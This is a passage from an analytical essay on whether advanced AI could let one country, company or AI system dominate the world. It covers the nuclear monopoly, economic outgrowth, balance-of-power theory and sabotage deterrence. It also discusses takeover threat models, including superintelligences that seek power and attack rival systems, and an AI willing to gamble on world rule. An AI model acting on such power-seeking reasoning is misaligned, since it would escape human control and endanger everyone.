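The conversion from years to months assumes that making weapons speeds up as much as designing them. An AI could design a better fighter plane in an afternoon, but an air force would still need factories and materials to build thousands of them. If research runs 100 times as fast and production only five times, a four-month lead gives the leader about 30 years of research at today's pace but less than two years of production. The leader could still win with weapons that need little manufacturing, such as cyberattacks.

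The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have used it to create a singleton. It could have threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, a course that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured. Or it could have bargained for a United Nations without vetoes and with sole control of nuclear weapons. Neither happened, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

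The monopoly might not have been enough. In the discussion under Grace's summary of the chapter, one reader argued that bombing Soviet cities could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A third pointed out that a government will usually refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared only about the expected result might accept it.

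The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to rule the world. But it had few bombs and needed aircraft to deliver them, and a superintelligence might give its owner safer and less violent ways to take control.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, a possibility Davidson explores in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

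Davidson expects this to change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include robots that can do physical work. At present a country can't turn extra output into extra workers very quickly. With AGI it can spend the output on chips and robots, which do more work and produce more output. Growth could then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He uses the equation

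Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed. In this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01, the larger one pulls away slowly and then very quickly.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
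|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The follower's output reaches 2, the leader's starting level, at t = 50, so the follower is always 50 periods behind. The equation also makes the leader's output infinite at t = 50, so growth must depart from the equation before then. If both economies eventually stop at the same physical limit, the follower catches up and the leader's dominance is temporary.

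One country could dominate even if growth never gets anywhere near infinite. In a footnote, Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its competitor's. At 3% growth, this is a lead of about 14 years. If the competitor follows the same path 14 years later, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times as large and more than 99% of the total.

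He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. If growth merely rises to a new steady rate, the leader's share stops increasing once the other countries reach the same rate.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose everyone has AGI, and the United States cuts itself off while the other countries trade with one another. In the same equation, the American economy starts at 1 and the rest of the world's at 3. The American share falls to 10% after 25 periods and to about 0.5% after 33. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, on its own or with its allies.

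Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States from about 25% of world output to about 70%. His footnotes base this on Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now one third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8:3, the United States would produce 8/11, or about 73%, of the total. The same calculation takes China from 20% to about 67%.

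The arithmetic is slightly conservative, since the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose from 1:99 to 8:92, or about 8.6 times. The comparison is much weaker. It uses a single country, and the period starts more than two centuries before the industrial revolution, so part of the increase had other causes. A country with 1% of world output can also gain seven percentage points at others' expense more easily than one with 25% can gain nearly 50. Still, the United States would need only a threefold increase in its ratio to reach half of world output, and Davidson notes that it and its allies together already produce more than half.

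The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Even a dominant United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would greatly reduce output, perhaps to a third of its previous level in every country. But if output doubles every year, the leader recovers in about 19 months, and its share of world output stays the same because every country's output falls by the same proportion. The leader might also use the threat of ending trade to win a deal that let it keep growing faster than everyone else.

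This answer depends on both sides suffering equal damage. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output, and a break in trade cuts its economy to a third of its size while the rest of the world loses only a third of its output. The American share then falls to 43%, which is below the threshold, and the equation favours the rest of the world instead. A country with excellent AI but no supply of new chips could easily suffer more.

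### Can others copy fast enough?

Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, the most convincing. Everyone else can copy what the leader has to invent. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology that already existed. Customers can distil the leader's AI models, and engineers can take apart any robot or phone they can buy.

A government could forbid such sales, but companies would oppose a ban. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain. The sale reduces America's future share of world output, but that loss is spread over the whole country, so the seller has little reason to care about it.

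Davidson also expects much of the new production to happen abroad. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in their existing factories. Those robots build more robots in Germany, where the government can tax them. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the factory owners may keep most of the profit. This supports the pluralist case, because competition inside the leading country makes it harder for that country to dominate the others.

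In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's economy is moving 100 times as fast as before, a product will be obsolete long before German engineers have worked out how to make it. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, either bought from America or supplied by a Chinese developer six months behind. But he conceded that six months might be too far behind, because at the height of a very rapid explosion in AI research, a lead that long could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

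Their remaining disagreement is about how fast factories and robots could be built. Davidson expects progress in AI software to stall at some point, after which followers soon have equally good AI. If it then takes many years to fill the world with robots, followers have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to be well into its industrial boom by then. He puts the chance that superintelligences could design and build something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months at between 5% and 50%.

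Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop know-how from spreading. A group that had seized power at home might make that effort. So might the United States and its allies, by extending their controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. Neither case looks much like an unchecked race, in which companies would sell their technology abroad.

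### Would the allies hold together?

The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects to be left out of a later round has a reason to oppose the first one.

Davidson thinks two answers are particularly strong. A bloc of democracies may have a shared ideology that no smaller group within it could use to justify leaving. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. A LessWrong reader questioned the second answer, arguing that governments can control rich elites partly because the rest of the population also has economic power. If the owners of AI hold nearly all the wealth, it is less obvious where the government's strength would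 come from.

### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than any other country's. Davidson distinguishes two ways this could matter.

If the first country to reach space can claim everything, a modest lead could turn into control of more than 99% of resources. This might not happen, because a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of what is available, especially if the others saw the danger in time. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because it is ahead in technology. If there were no new resources to claim, the others would eventually learn the same technology and catch up. They couldn't catch up if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system.

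Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that an economic lead is not enough for domination while nuclear deterrence holds. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington can't dictate to either of them. Davidson agreed that his essay should have dealt with this. He replied that a country with a large enough economic lead might eventually find a way to disable its enemies' nuclear weapons, and that even if it didn't, Russia and North Korea would control only a tiny fraction of a civilisation that had spread into space.

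His second reply changes what domination means. A country that owned most of the solar system would shape the long-term future, but it would not be a singleton if it could not force a nuclear-armed neighbour to obey. The 80 years since 1945 also support Winter-Levy's point for any period when retaliation remains possible.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its competitors and then buying up most of the chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking power, but it would still need factories, machines and robots. He estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy that much, so the leader would have to build robots and factories that build more of themselves.

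Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and still has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Starting capital | Time before others catch up | Doubling time | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 1 month | $512 trillion |
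| $1 trillion | 9 months | 2 months | $23 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 12 months | $1.7 trillion |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 1 month | $16 trillion |

Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, as in the third row, and he initially thought much faster growth was unlikely. The company must also keep its monopoly for the whole nine months, and its government must allow it to build an industrial base that it could turn into an army. The calculation leaves out growth in the rest of the world, though other countries would probably use only part of their capital for expansion.

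He later changed his mind about when to start counting. A company that had just built AGI would be worse at designing robots than the same company after rapidly improving its software. By then it would have far better AI and would already have spent months on experiments. It could also learn from each generation of robots before building the next, while everyone else was still on the first. A reader added that the doubling time could start at 2.4 months, as long as it halved with every three doublings. Nine doublings would then still take about nine months.

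Even so, Davidson came to regard nine months and $1 trillion as generous. With the numbers he now finds most plausible, shown in the last row, the company ends up with about 4% of the capital it needs. To grow from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months, its capital would have to double between ten and eleven times, or about once every 17 days on average. With a two-month lead, which was more typical of the top developers in late 2026, the average doubling would have to take less than six days. Davidson expects doubling times to keep falling and considers the scenario more plausible than he once did, but he would still bet against it.

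Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. ASML might refuse to help the leader without a good price, because it could deal with the runner-up instead in six months. Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligence could hire away ASML's staff, steal its data or buy from its suppliers. Davidson thought this would take many months, because some of the knowledge exists only in people's heads and the suppliers spent years producing the parts.

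In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano wrote that a company could become rich faster if what it already owned became much more valuable. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% if the ability to do AI research became worth more than everything else. But this would have to be unexpected, because otherwise others would invest in the same thing beforehand. Such a surprise was easier to imagine in 2014, when he wrote this, than it is now. He also thought such a company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's.

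### The political route

The remaining route is through institutions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. When the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing, it has to follow someone's instructions, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AI then improves rapidly into a superintelligence, the board controls a system that might be able to automate the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed or outmanoeuvre their leaders. Nobody could force the project to share this power, though it could choose to.

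This assumes that the AI does what the board wants. If the leader cannot control its AI, the AI, rather than the leader, holds any power they gain.

Whether a project gets that far depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how much help the project needs from outsiders and who runs it. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can watch the company and can take it over. Other countries could restrain a project led by a single government by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips unless they get a copy of the model. An international project would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies.

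A company might get around its government by working with it, as in the merged national project that 80,000 Hours imagined. Kokotajlo worries that the leading developer could persuade the United States to pool rival companies' computing power in such a project to beat China. Under the details of the plan, the project would run the smartest available AI, or the most advanced company's executives would be in charge. The leader would then control its rivals' chips without building or buying any. A short lead is most useful on this route because it needs no robots or weapons and politicians can reach such a deal in weeks. However, it works only if officials don't notice what they are giving away, or don't mind.

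If the first project may end up governing the world, its internal rules matter greatly. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for government leadership, shared control among several democracies, and large benefits for countries outside the project, along with credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Each member should have a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by its present size. If votes changed with population, a country could take over by creating millions of digital citizens, while giving every country one vote would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much influence as an American.

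The case for leaving out the world's other governments is less convincing. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. But the second step brings in most of humanity, and those people have just as much at stake. A more practical reason for leaving them out is that the United States would probably refuse to join a project that required it to give up so much power.

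Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. The members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, did something similar, but none of them could have used its communications satellites to overrule the others. If one member of the AI arrangement gained sole control of a superintelligence before the renegotiation, the rest would have no way to hold it to the agreement.

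## Is a balance among several AI powers stable?

A country that falls behind in AI still has factories, soldiers and allies, and a company that falls behind can ask a government for help. Step 4 of the concentration argument requires all of these to fail. Pluralists can argue that the weak usually form alliances against the strong, as European states did against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

### Do weaker states combine against the strongest?

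Scholars of international relations call this idea balance-of-power theory. The best-known version, which the political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1979, starts from the fact that no world government protects states. When one state threatens to dominate, the others arm themselves and copy its methods (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). Waltz believed these responses had kept any one state from dominating for long throughout history.

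Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) used eight new case studies from outside modern Europe. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the cases, which run from 900 BCE to 1900 CE. Six of them show the range.

| State system | Period | What happened |
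|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria came to dominate |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia dominated the wider region but failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BCE | Rome began its rise to dominance |
| Northern India | 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha grew into the Maurya empire |
| China | Up to 221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
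| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China led a hierarchy of neighbouring states |

The other two studies cover Rome's political institutions and the states of the Americas between 1400 and 1800. Again and again, one state gained control over the foreign policy of most others.

According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the book's broader survey covers more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was unusual in never falling under a single power.

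This does not imply a 50% chance that AI ends in domination. Kaufman and colleagues measured frequency in decades, so one empire that lasted 300 years counts for more than several short-lived balances. Their detailed cases are also poor evidence of how often balancing fails, because they chose them to test Waltz's universal claim about "every period", which a few clear exceptions are enough to refute. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and likewise concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics, though he thought a weaker version of the theory might survive.

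### Why balancing fails

Resisting a rising power is hard, and every threatened state would rather have another state do it. Kaufman and colleagues explain that distant states tend to leave the job to the rising power's neighbours, while others join the strongest side for a share of the gains. States may also be unsure which of several ambitious rivals is the real danger. A clever leader can exploit all this by buying off opponents one at a time. Qin broke up hostile alliances in China this way, using separate deals and bribes.

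A leader in AI could use access to its models to keep other countries from uniting against it. Suppose ten countries consider an embargo on the leader. Any country that joined would lose access to the best models, and the leader could offer cheap access to the first two that refuse. Copying the leader's methods also carries political risk at home, because reforms that strengthen a state usually threaten powerful people within it.

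Wohlforth and colleagues found that domination is likely when a rising state can govern what it conquers well enough to grow stronger from it and no new great power arrives from outside. Europe avoided domination partly because Russia and then the United States entered its politics from the edges.

Both conditions look worse for pluralists in a world with advanced AI. Ancient empires struggled to find loyal officials for distant provinces, but the owner of a capable AI could run copies of it in every tax office. There is also no undiscovered continent left where a new great power could emerge. A new AI power could still arise within the existing system, but only if it could get the chips and know-how.

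A balance also depends on whether others see the leader as a threat. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over five centuries and found that European states often combined against the leading power on land. States were much less likely to combine against the leading sea power, and more likely to ally with it than against it. The more powerful it was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Levy and Thompson suggest this is because sea powers mainly want access to markets and have less interest in taking other great powers' territory.

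An AI leader that sells its models abroad looks more like a sea power, so other countries may not resist while it pulls ahead. That lack of resistance would be harmless if the leader only ever wanted customers, but dangerous if its lead could later become a military advantage, because resistance would start too late. Time matters much more here than it did in Europe, where Revolutionary and Napoleonic France fought seven coalitions over more than 20 years before its final defeat. The leading AI developers are months apart.

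According to an Oxford University Press article, a state's lasting dominance depends on legitimacy, shared institutions and restraint. Chinese emperors, for example, mostly left Korea, Vietnam and Japan to govern themselves, and exchanged gifts for tribute. The article goes too far in presenting China's unity as permanent after 221 BCE, since China split into three kingdoms in the third century CE and later spent long periods divided between north and south. Those divisions support the pluralist view that domination can break down. But rebellions usually need soldiers or officials to change sides, and a ruler with an automated army would depend less on either.

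### Why the nuclear monopoly did not become world rule

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% and kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, notes that key American analyses over the years also concluded that nuclear weapons would not make the Soviet Union give up.

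American leaders were also reluctant to start a war. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of striking first became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning. It conflicted with a strong American ideal of never striking the first blow, so its supporters tended to discuss it cryptically.

The American nuclear monopoly probably made the Soviet government more careful without giving the United States control over it. In June 1948, while the monopoly still held, the Soviet government blockaded West Berlin. But it did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and it lifted the blockade after 11 months.

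The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the Americans expected. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, with help from spies inside the American project. A leader in AI could also overestimate its lead, and a planned takeover that depends on a nine-month lead fails if the lead is only five months.

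A nuclear bomb can destroy a city but can't govern it, and owning 50 bombs did very little to help anyone build the next 50. An advanced AI, by contrast, could do research, run factories and plan operations, so its owner might use a temporary monopoly to extend its lead. If the AI could disable an enemy's weapons without killing anyone, its owner would also have fewer moral reasons to hold back. The nuclear case is good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful weapon doesn't automatically lead to world rule, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could remove the obstacles the Americans faced.

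### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower that cannot catch up might instead sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue for using this threat as a deterrent. If a country made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and because every country expects this, none makes the bid. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

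Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack data centres and power supplies with computer viruses, and finally bomb the buildings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on what would provoke each response and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

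Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the harm, while the leader's project still looks like research. It works only if

detection time + decision time + strike time < time until the project is safe from attack.

If a rival needs three months to notice a breakthrough, one month to decide and one to strike, it can stop a project that takes a year to become dangerous, but not one that takes four months.

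Noticing the breakthrough may be the hardest part. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better algorithm or an unreleased model. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fairly little computation to train, a decisive advance might not require unusual data centre construction. Spies could help, as they did in the 1940s, but a project run mainly by AI has fewer people for them to recruit.

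Rivals would also have to know when to act. Nobody has identified a level of capability at which an AI could dominate the world, and if progress is gradual, each new model will look only slightly more dangerous than the last. Rivals may therefore act too late if they wait until they are certain. Acting on suspicion makes it more likely that a false alarm will lead to an attack. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

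A strike must then do lasting damage. A developer can store copies of a trained model in many places, so destroying one data centre might delay it by only a few weeks. Destroying most of its computing power would be much more effective, but would mean attacking dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. The historian Niall Ferguson recalls a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026). In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that the threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was not credible because carrying it out risked catastrophe. A threat to bomb American data centres over an ambiguous training run has the same weakness.

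These objections apply most strongly to relying on sabotage to stop a sudden, secret breakthrough. Even imperfect sabotage could delay a slower project that needs a large, visible concentration of chips, giving countries time to negotiate. But sabotage would protect only countries able to carry it out. China might be able to deter the United States this way, but Brazil probably couldn't deter either of them.

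An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries will rush if a rival takes the lead, because only the winner would gain supremacy while everyone would share the risk of extinction. Each government would therefore launch an unsafe system to keep its rival from launching first.

Whether that is rational depends on how bad it is to lose. Give victory a value of 1, catastrophe 0 and defeat some value d in between. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if only the rival races and 50% if both do, and that two racers are equally likely to win. A government should race if

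0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5d) > 0.7d.

If defeat is worth 0.2, racing scores 0.30 and holding back scores 0.14. The government should hold back if defeat is worth 0.6, because holding back then scores 0.42 and racing 0.40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a believable promise to leave the loser its independence could matter as much as a threat. The Lowy Institute article treats defeat as a complete loss of sovereignty, and the rush to launch follows largely from that assumption.

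Ferguson favours a détente based on AI arms control, like the agreements the superpowers reached after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He expects it to calm the race between American companies too, because they would face less pressure to cut corners if the country were not trying to beat China. However, the nuclear agreements covered missiles, which the other side could count, and test explosions, which it could detect. If the most important advances in AI leave no visible trace, an agreement to limit them would face the same difficulty as sabotage.

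### Can a government restrain its own leading company?

A company's own government is a much stronger opponent, because it can tax the company, raid its offices, cut off its electricity and arrest its executives.

Governments can act quickly when they want to. On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court struck down the order on 2 June. Ordinary competition law is far slower. The United States sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. An AI company with a three-month lead could exploit it before a lawsuit ended, but would have trouble resisting a government that sent in the police.

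The English East India Company is a harder case. It began as a trading company, but by the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers, larger than Britain's own. Parliament tightened its control over the company in 1773 and 1784 and took over its Indian territories in 1858. The government prevailed, but only after the company had conquered most of India. Britain then kept the empire, so the people the company had ruled still had a distant ruler.

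An AI company is more exposed to government control than the East India Company was, because most of its data centres and staff are within its own government's reach. But its power might be harder for officials to assess than the East India Company's army was in 1773, because they may need the AI company's help to judge what its unreleased models can do.

Governments may also be unwilling to restrain AI companies. In June 2026, Ferguson wrote that the American government had consciously decided not to regulate AI. The White House had asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, and the agency responsible for AI standards had a budget of only $10 million. An order signed that month asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. A government that fears losing to China also has a reason to help its leading company rather than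 hold it back.

The state is a strong check on a company that tries to rule openly, provided officials see the danger in time and still control the state. But if the government seized the company, it would gain the same lead and could become the dominant power itself.

### Attack, defence and delay

If the rivals are AI systems acting for themselves, governments may not be able to keep the balance. In their draft on the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when a contest between such systems would leave one survivor and when it would leave several. They assume that each system wants power, can improve itself and knows how gaining power would help it.

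Their simplest model has a leader and a follower. Both need the same time to develop into systems capable of acting, but the follower starts later by a lag L. The leader then needs time A to prepare and carry out an attack, and the follower needs time D to prepare a defence. A single winner emerges if

A < L + D.

The time both systems spend developing appears on each side and cancels out, so a slow takeoff helps preserve the balance only if it shortens the lag or gives the follower a better defence.

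In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a single winner emerges if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. This person might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The model makes it easy to see what people disagree about, but its answer depends mostly on the numbers they put in.

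Suppose the gaps of late 2026 persist until systems like these exist, and a defence takes one month. The table shows how long an attack would have to take for the balance to survive.

| Leader and follower | Lag | If defence starts after takeoff | If defence starts three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top American developers | 1–2 months | More than 2–3 months | Any length |
| United States and China | 4–6 months | More than 5–7 months | More than 2–4 months |

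Early preparation could therefore stabilise the balance as much as closing the lag would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws. The last column holds only if the follower's weaker AI can build a defence that stops the leader's stronger AI, which may not be possible.

Attackers may well have the advantage in cyberwarfare, at least while both sides invest little. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender has repaired 90% of its flaws and the attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repairing 99% reduces that chance to about 10%. Heavy investment can therefore give the defender the advantage.

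### Would the leader choose to attack?

In the simplest model, the leader always attacks. A more realistic version has it compare the value of winning (V), of attacking and failing (F) and of not attacking (N). It attacks if its chance of success is above

(N − F) / (V − F).

If the leading power values winning at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 40, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 17%. If failure would be no worse than peace, any chance is enough. If failure would bring devastating retaliation, valued at −100, the leader needs a chance above 75%. Nuclear weapons could therefore help to preserve a balance among AI powers, as long as the attack would not disable them too.

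Doubt about who is ahead also helps keep the balance stable, because a system that attacks from second place may lose its chance to defend itself and be destroyed. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed for the leader and certain to fail for the follower, and a system thinks it is equally likely to be either. It estimates its chance of success at 50%, below the 75% it needs, so it holds back. It would have attacked if it had known it was ahead.

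Secrecy about who is ahead may discourage the leader from attacking, but it may also keep rivals from stopping the leader, because deterrence by sabotage requires them to see who is ahead. Openness has the opposite effects. Which is safer depends on whether rivals would sabotage a visible leader before it attacked.

More competitors make a single winner less likely, since the leader has to defeat all of them. If it had an independent 92% chance of defeating each rival, it would defeat all three rivals 78% of the time and all ten 43% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies use many of the same chips, programs and cloud services, and one flaw could expose them all. Ten developers that depend on one cloud company are therefore a less reliable balance than three that do not.

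Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out bargaining. Rivals who expect a costly fight usually have something to gain from a deal, but a follower that makes concessions may only strengthen a leader that attacks later anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade could make the leader keep its word. Private information is another obstacle to a deal, because each side has reason to exaggerate its strength. Their analysis also assumes a single encounter, in which an attack either disables a rival permanently or fails and a completed defence works against everyone forever, whereas real balances have to survive repeated crises.

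Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a balance partly because of a thought experiment. If one in ten superintelligences shared human values, a single winner would have a 90% chance of not sharing them, while a large population would include many that did. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one shares them is about 88%. This figure assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', but developers who train their models in similar ways could all make the same mistake. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that people might die in a long war between superintelligences even if some of the systems were trying to protect them.

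### Could peaceful competition end in one agency?

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that domination can emerge even if nobody plans it. He imagined a society without a state, where people pay private agencies to protect them and settle disputes. Eventually, the customers of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right.

In Nozick's account, if two protection agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's customers switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, customers move or change agencies until each agency has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they avoid more expensive battles by agreeing to accept the decisions of a common judge. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of law. Nozick thought protection differed from most products because its value depends on how strong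 other people's protection is, so a slightly weaker agency may lose every fight.

In some uses of AI, too, a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. A model that defends a computer network or negotiates a contract may be worth little against a superior opponent, whereas one that writes recipes is no less useful because a neighbour has a better one. Customers for such competitive uses would then move to the strongest supplier even if the others were cheaper. The territorial case also has a plausible counterpart in a world split between American and Chinese AI, each dominant among its own country's allies.

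Defenders of private protection usually reply that agencies can settle disputes without merging. Two agencies can agree on an arbitrator in advance, as companies often do in contracts, and different pairs can choose different arbitrators. The resulting network has no central authority, and a customer who dislikes one agency can still leave it. The economist David Friedman argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that stability depends on the number of agencies. Two or three might conspire to become a government, but if there were 10,000, a few that started behaving like a government would lose their customers to the rest.

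That reply is less reassuring for AI pluralists than it seems, because three companies led the field in November 2026. The economist Tyler Cowen added in 1992 that agencies able to cooperate on disputes could also cooperate to keep out newcomers. AI developers might do this by agreeing on security standards that only they can meet. But AI companies have states above them and Nozick's agencies did not, so his argument applies better to countries. Countries also differ from his agencies, because most people can't switch countries as easily as they switch suppliers.

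### Merger by treaty

Nozick's evenly matched agencies end up with a common judge, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers a similar outcome for AI powers. Several powers might survive the arrival of advanced AI and later unite by treaty. All of them would gain by avoiding wars, arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space. Treaties often fail today because countries can't verify or enforce compliance. AI could make inspection easier, and the parties could jointly build an AI to enforce the agreement.

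AI might not make inspection better, because it could also help countries hide things. Countries would also have to trust the enforcing AI and agree on its instructions before handing it any power. If they managed this, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, even though nobody had won the race.

A balance would still have mattered, because it determines which powers can refuse to sign a deal. Suppose three powers have 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's military strength. The smallest can demand safeguards, because the others would rather have its agreement than risk a war. If the leader grows to 98% before they make a deal, the other two have little to bargain with. The point when the leader reaches Davidson's threshold of half of world output would therefore be a natural time for the others to insist on a deal, while they could still resist together.

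The American states are a partial precedent for a union of AI powers. After independence, 13 states kept most of their powers under a loose confederation. In 1787 their delegates drafted a constitution with a stronger central government, and all 13 had joined by 1790. The states shared a language and had just fought a common enemy, and several feared European powers on their borders. A union of the world's AI powers would have no shared culture or outside enemy to hold it together, though fear of losing control of AI might do so instead.

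Leaving that union proved much harder than joining it. Eleven states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, and the others forced them back in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. A treaty enforced by a superintelligence could make leaving impossible, so its members would need to agree on rules for withdrawing or changing the terms before they activated the superintelligence.

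## Can power concentrate even if no developer wins?

Even with a lasting balance among AI developers, the rest of society could lose power. Ten evenly matched companies could together take over most of the work that people now do for pay. The people who lost that work might also lose much of their influence over employers and governments.

### Huge companies with tiny profits

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which competition keeps AI companies' profits low. They suppose that world output, now about $110 trillion a year, grows by 10% a year, as South Korea's and China's economies have at times in recent decades, and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. By then four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, around 15 times as much as Walmart or Amazon does now. But competition forces prices down almost to the cost of electricity and computing,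 so each company's profit is only about 1% of its revenue, or $100 billion a year. American grocery shops have similar margins.

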